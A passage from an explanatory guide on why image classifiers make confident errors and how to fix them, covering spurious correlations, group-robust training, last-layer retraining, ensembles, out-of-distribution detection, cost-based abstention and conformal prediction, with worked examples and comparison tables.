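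This relies on networks learning the spurious feature first, so that the early mistakes come largely from the minority. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar supports this for a small network and a spurious feature that almost always matches the label. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and waterbirds on land made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set.

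Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. But the developer has to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat the listed examples, and choosing well requires a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

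The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 pictures with group labels worked as well as the full validation set. With half that number, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy assumes the network has already learned the core feature and only its last layer gives it too little weight. Their results for the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background support this assumption. The network got 38.4% of its worst group right on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

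One remedy is to keep the model's earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. The earlier cow-and-camel model had a weight of 2 on shape and 5 on ground, so it gives a cow on sand a score of 2 − 5 = −3 and answers "camel" with 95% confidence. On balanced data the ground doesn't predict the label, so its best weight is close to zero. If the shape keeps its weight of 2, the same cow scores about +2 and the model answers "cow" with about 88% confidence.

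The next table gives worst-group accuracy from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and its spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
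| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels and far less computation. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue for most of those pictures.

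The balance of the retraining data matters more than the retraining itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer on held-out data did not improve on standard training when that data had the same mix of groups as the training data. They attribute the gains that earlier researchers reported without group labels mainly to steps that balanced the groups indirectly, such as equalising the classes.

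Retraining only the last layer can also fall short, because the rest of the network may not have learned the needed features well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks trained on images that paired a simple digit with a harder photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, retraining the last layer was less effective at recovering the vehicle feature. They also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. Retraining the last layer on pictures without natural textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21% to 34%, but training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%. Last-layer retraining also cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76% to 65%, although adding ordinary pictures to the retraining set avoided most of that loss.

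### Where the group methods break down

All these methods need minority examples. Just Train Twice, for example, repeats exceptions in the training set, so it has nothing to repeat if there are none. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds data with a version in which the background always matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.4% to 61.3% with Just Train Twice and from 89.7% to 48.2% with last-layer retraining.

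A handful of minority-group examples may not be enough to correct a model either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on 800 images with only eight in each minority group, then tried to correct the networks. In one task, which used photographs of people with and without blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before correction, 39.4% with group DRO and 35.8% with last-layer retraining. The network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so their loss was close to zero and produced little gradient to change the last layer.

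Those 32 images came from the original training set, and Delzer and Bender say this probably weakened the method. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8% on microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, where each group had 93 retraining images.

The method that worked most consistently in their tests generated the missing examples. An image generator altered each picture until the network changed its answer. If the altered picture still belonged to its original class, they added it to the training data under that label. This raised worst-group accuracy to 52.1% on the blond-hair task but lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2% on one set of tissue images. An expert would normally check the altered pictures, but these tests used a model trained on balanced data, which a developer trying to remove a spurious feature is unlikely to have.

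*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups become even smaller when there are several spurious features. With two classes, one yes/no feature gives four groups, and three give 16. Finding the groups automatically is also hard. When Delzer and Bender tried one clustering method, only 20% of the pictures it put in one minority group belonged there.

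Correct labels help group DRO, because it directs training towards groups with high loss, and mislabelled examples have high loss too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. The paper's own method gives more weight to training pictures whose features resemble those of minority pictures with the same label in a validation set, regardless of their loss. Its worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%.

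Without the added errors, their method and group DRO were almost equal on Waterbirds, and on CelebA their method scored 90.4% and group DRO 89.3%. Newer methods have therefore reduced the need for group labels more than they have raised accuracy.

Balancing the groups can also distort a model's confidence. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the training pictures but half of a set with four equal groups. A model that learns the right probabilities for the balanced set multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about 77/23, or 3.3. A picture with a 25% chance of showing a waterbird under the original mix then gets about 53%. If the model will be used on pictures with the original mix, the developer can correct for this by dividing the odds by the same factor.

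These comparisons measure accuracy, so a developer still has to count the confident errors in each group afterwards. None of the methods helps with inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a horse.

### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several networks separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities. According to Google PAIR's guide *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, separately trained networks tend to be confident in different answers on inputs unlike the training data, where training generally doesn't constrain them.

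Suppose five networks classify a photo of a horse and give "cow" probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 10% and 3%. Four of them are at least 95% confident that the animal is or isn't a cow, but the average probability of "cow" is 61%. For an ordinary cow, all five might give 98% or more, so the average stays high. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the members' average confidence, and it is lower when their highest probabilities belong to different classes.

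As this account predicts, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 in the first section disagreed more often about objects in unusual settings. How much an ensemble's confidence drops also depends on the kind of network. Google PAIR's illustrations show more uncertainty far from the data for models made of several linear pieces than for models with a single straight boundary.

Ensembles fail when the members make the same mistake. If all five networks learned to associate sand with camels, each may give a cow on sand a 95% probability of being a camel, and the average will then also be 95%. This is likely to happen when the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature, as in the earlier experiment with digits and vehicles. Averaging also doesn't stop a deliberate search for fooling images, as the earlier test with three networks showed.

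Averaging several networks' predictions usually reduces overconfidence on familiar inputs, but it can make an already underconfident model worse. It also multiplies the compute needed for training and use by the number of networks. Google PAIR mentions versions that need less compute because they combine many possible last layers on top of one shared network.

### Training on outliers

A developer can also give the network examples of inputs it should be unsure about. Outlier training adds pictures from outside the known classes and penalises confidence on them. The loss becomes

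average cross-entropy on labelled examples + λ · average over outliers of (−(1/K) · Σₖ ln pₖ)

where K is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the cow-and-camel classifier, the added term for a picture of a horse is 0.69 if both classes get 50%, and 2.31 if one gets 99%. Training therefore pushes the two probabilities together.

Training on outliers lowers the network's confidence on those outliers and on inputs it represents in a similar way. Training on horses as outliers may lower its confidence on donkeys, but training on tractors probably won't. ACET, which trains on noise, barely changed a network's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A developer should therefore train on pictures of whatever people are likely to submit by mistake, and hold back some kinds of outlier to test whether confidence falls on those too.

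Outlier training doesn't help with cows on sand unless the developer includes them as outliers, which teaches the model to be unsure about real cows. The model can also become unsure about other known classes if nobody checks the outliers for pictures of them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and rejects those beyond a cut-off. Many detectors work with an existing classifier without retraining it. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence, while others measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. Researchers often set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

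That share depends heavily on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, so they closely match the familiar ones in source and style. Across 21 detectors and all the classifiers tested, the lowest share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted was 64.4%. For the classifier that did best on other test sets, the figure averaged 21.2% on those sets and 65.0% on this one.

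Older results may overstate how hard the easy cases are. Cleaning 11 existing test sets lowered the average share of wrongly accepted pictures from 22.6% to 12.2%, presumably because some pictures meant to be unfamiliar had shown known classes.

No detector is a safe default. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that plain confidence had an average error rate of 55% on unfamiliar images similar to the known classes and 35% on less similar ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how far features lie from the training examples relative to their usual spread, and a detector that uses it did much worse, at 79% and 62%. Yet in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier.

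Results can be worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector built without labelled examples of unreliable predictions had a median AUC within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. When used to decide when to abstain, current detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between random and perfect choices.

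Suppose 300 of 10,000 photographs show horses and the rest show cows or camels. A detector that accepts 64.4% of the horses and 95% of the cows and camels lets 193 horses through to the classifier. It rejects 107 horses and 485 cows and camels, so about four in five of its rejections are mistakes. The detector's usefulness depends on how much harm an error does and how easily a person can check the rejected pictures.

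A detector is unlikely to flag a cow on sand, because cows and sand are each common in the training set and only the combination is rare.

### When to abstain

Some errors will remain after the cause has a remedy, and some inputs don't contain enough information for anyone to answer. The system can then abstain when its confidence is too low. The right threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an error costs 3 and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

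p · 1 − (1 − p) · 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is above 75%. In general, if a right answer earns g, an error costs c and abstaining earns a, the system should answer when

p > (a + c) / (g + c)

Passing a case to a person usually costs something. If it costs 0.5, then a is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 62.5%.

The threshold applies to the true probability of being right, so the model's confidence has to match that probability. If answers at 80% confidence are right only 65% of the time, the system will give them and lose 0.4 on each, on average. Temperature scaling on familiar data can correct such a gap, though the correction may not hold when the data changes.

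Raising the confidence threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. If a calibrated model has 500 answers at 99% confidence, 300 at 85% and 200 at 60%, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increases expected accuracy from 87% to 99% but reduces coverage from 100% to 50%.

| Answer when confidence is above | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given | Errors | Total score |
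|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 87% | 130 | 480 |
| 75% | 80% | 94% | 50 | 600 |
| 90% | 50% | 99% | 5 | 480 |

The threshold of 75% gives the best score. A threshold of 90% prevents 45 more errors but also withholds 255 right answers, which is too many given their relative weights in the score.

Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs. It gets 950 right, 600 of them with 99% confidence and 350 with 99.95%, and mislabels 50 cows on sand as camels with 99.9% confidence. If it answers every time, its accuracy is 95%. Abstaining below 99.5% confidence removes 600 right answers and no wrong ones, so accuracy on the remaining 400 photographs falls to 87.5%. Removing the errors requires a threshold above 99.9%, which leaves only 35% of the photographs with an answer.

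Temperature scaling would keep the same order, so the system needs either a different signal, such as disagreement within an ensemble, or a model that doesn't rely on the ground.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It doesn't require the probabilities to be calibrated. A developer who wants a rate of 90% and has 999 labelled examples that the model didn't train on can proceed as follows:

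1. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct class.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns a photograph probabilities of 70% for cow, 25% for camel and 5% for horse, the set contains cow and camel. If it assigns 97% to cow, the set contains only cow. The system can answer when the set has one class and pass the case to a person otherwise.

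If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are sorted together. The set contains the correct class whenever the new score is among the 900 smallest, which happens with probability 900/1,000. Ties can only raise this probability. By the same reasoning, the cut-off for n calibration examples is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

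The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 999 examples, the rate for a particular calibration set will typically be within about one percentage point of 90%.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it may not hold for a particular kind of input. If 5% of the photographs show cows on sand and their sets never contain the right answer, the overall rate is still 90% as long as the rate for the other photographs is about 95%. A classifier that is 99.9% confident in "camel" can give the set "camel" for all of those cows. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of the single-class sets are right.

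Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each group, but only if the developer can tell which group an input belongs to during use without knowing its label. A 90% target also requires at least nine calibration examples in each group, and with exactly nine the cut-off is the largest score. If a group has only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to include every class.

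Overconfidence can make the sets useless even though the guarantee still holds. If the model gives the correct class a probability below 0.1% in more than a tenth of the calibration cases, the cut-off is above 0.999, so the sets include every class with a probability of at least 0.1%.

Shift breaks the guarantee because a new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones. If 10% of the calibration cases are rare, the overall rate is 90%. If half the cases in use are rare, the rate falls to 70%, and the output doesn't show the drop. The developer can correct for this by giving rare calibration cases more weight, provided the new mix is known and the cases within each kind haven't changed. A horse needs a different remedy, because a set drawn from the labels "cow" and "camel"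 can never contain the right answer.

### Matching causes and remedies

The table is for developers who have already checked the labels of the failed cases. "Group methods" means group DRO, Just Train Twice, and last-layer retraining on balanced data.

| Cause of the confident errors | Helps | Does little or nothing | Can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on familiar inputs | Temperature scaling; ensembles | Detectors of unfamiliar inputs | Balancing the groups without correcting the odds |
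| Spurious feature | More minority examples; group methods | Temperature scaling; detectors; ensembles whose members share the feature | Abstaining by confidence; strong weight decay or early stopping in standard training |
| Known class in an unfamiliar form | Labelled examples of that form; ensembles | Most detectors; group methods, if the training data lack the form | Temperatures below 1 |
| Input from no known class | Training on similar outliers; ensembles; detectors, if the input is very different | Group methods; conformal prediction | Temperatures below 1 |
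| Input that doesn't determine the answer | Abstention; conformal prediction; better information, such as a second photograph | Group methods; detectors | Training until the model is certain of every example |
| Fact with too little support in the training text | Abstaining when repeated answers disagree | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know |
| Interference from fine-tuning | Self-distillation; removing the unknown facts | Weak penalties on changes to the weights | More passes through the unknown facts |
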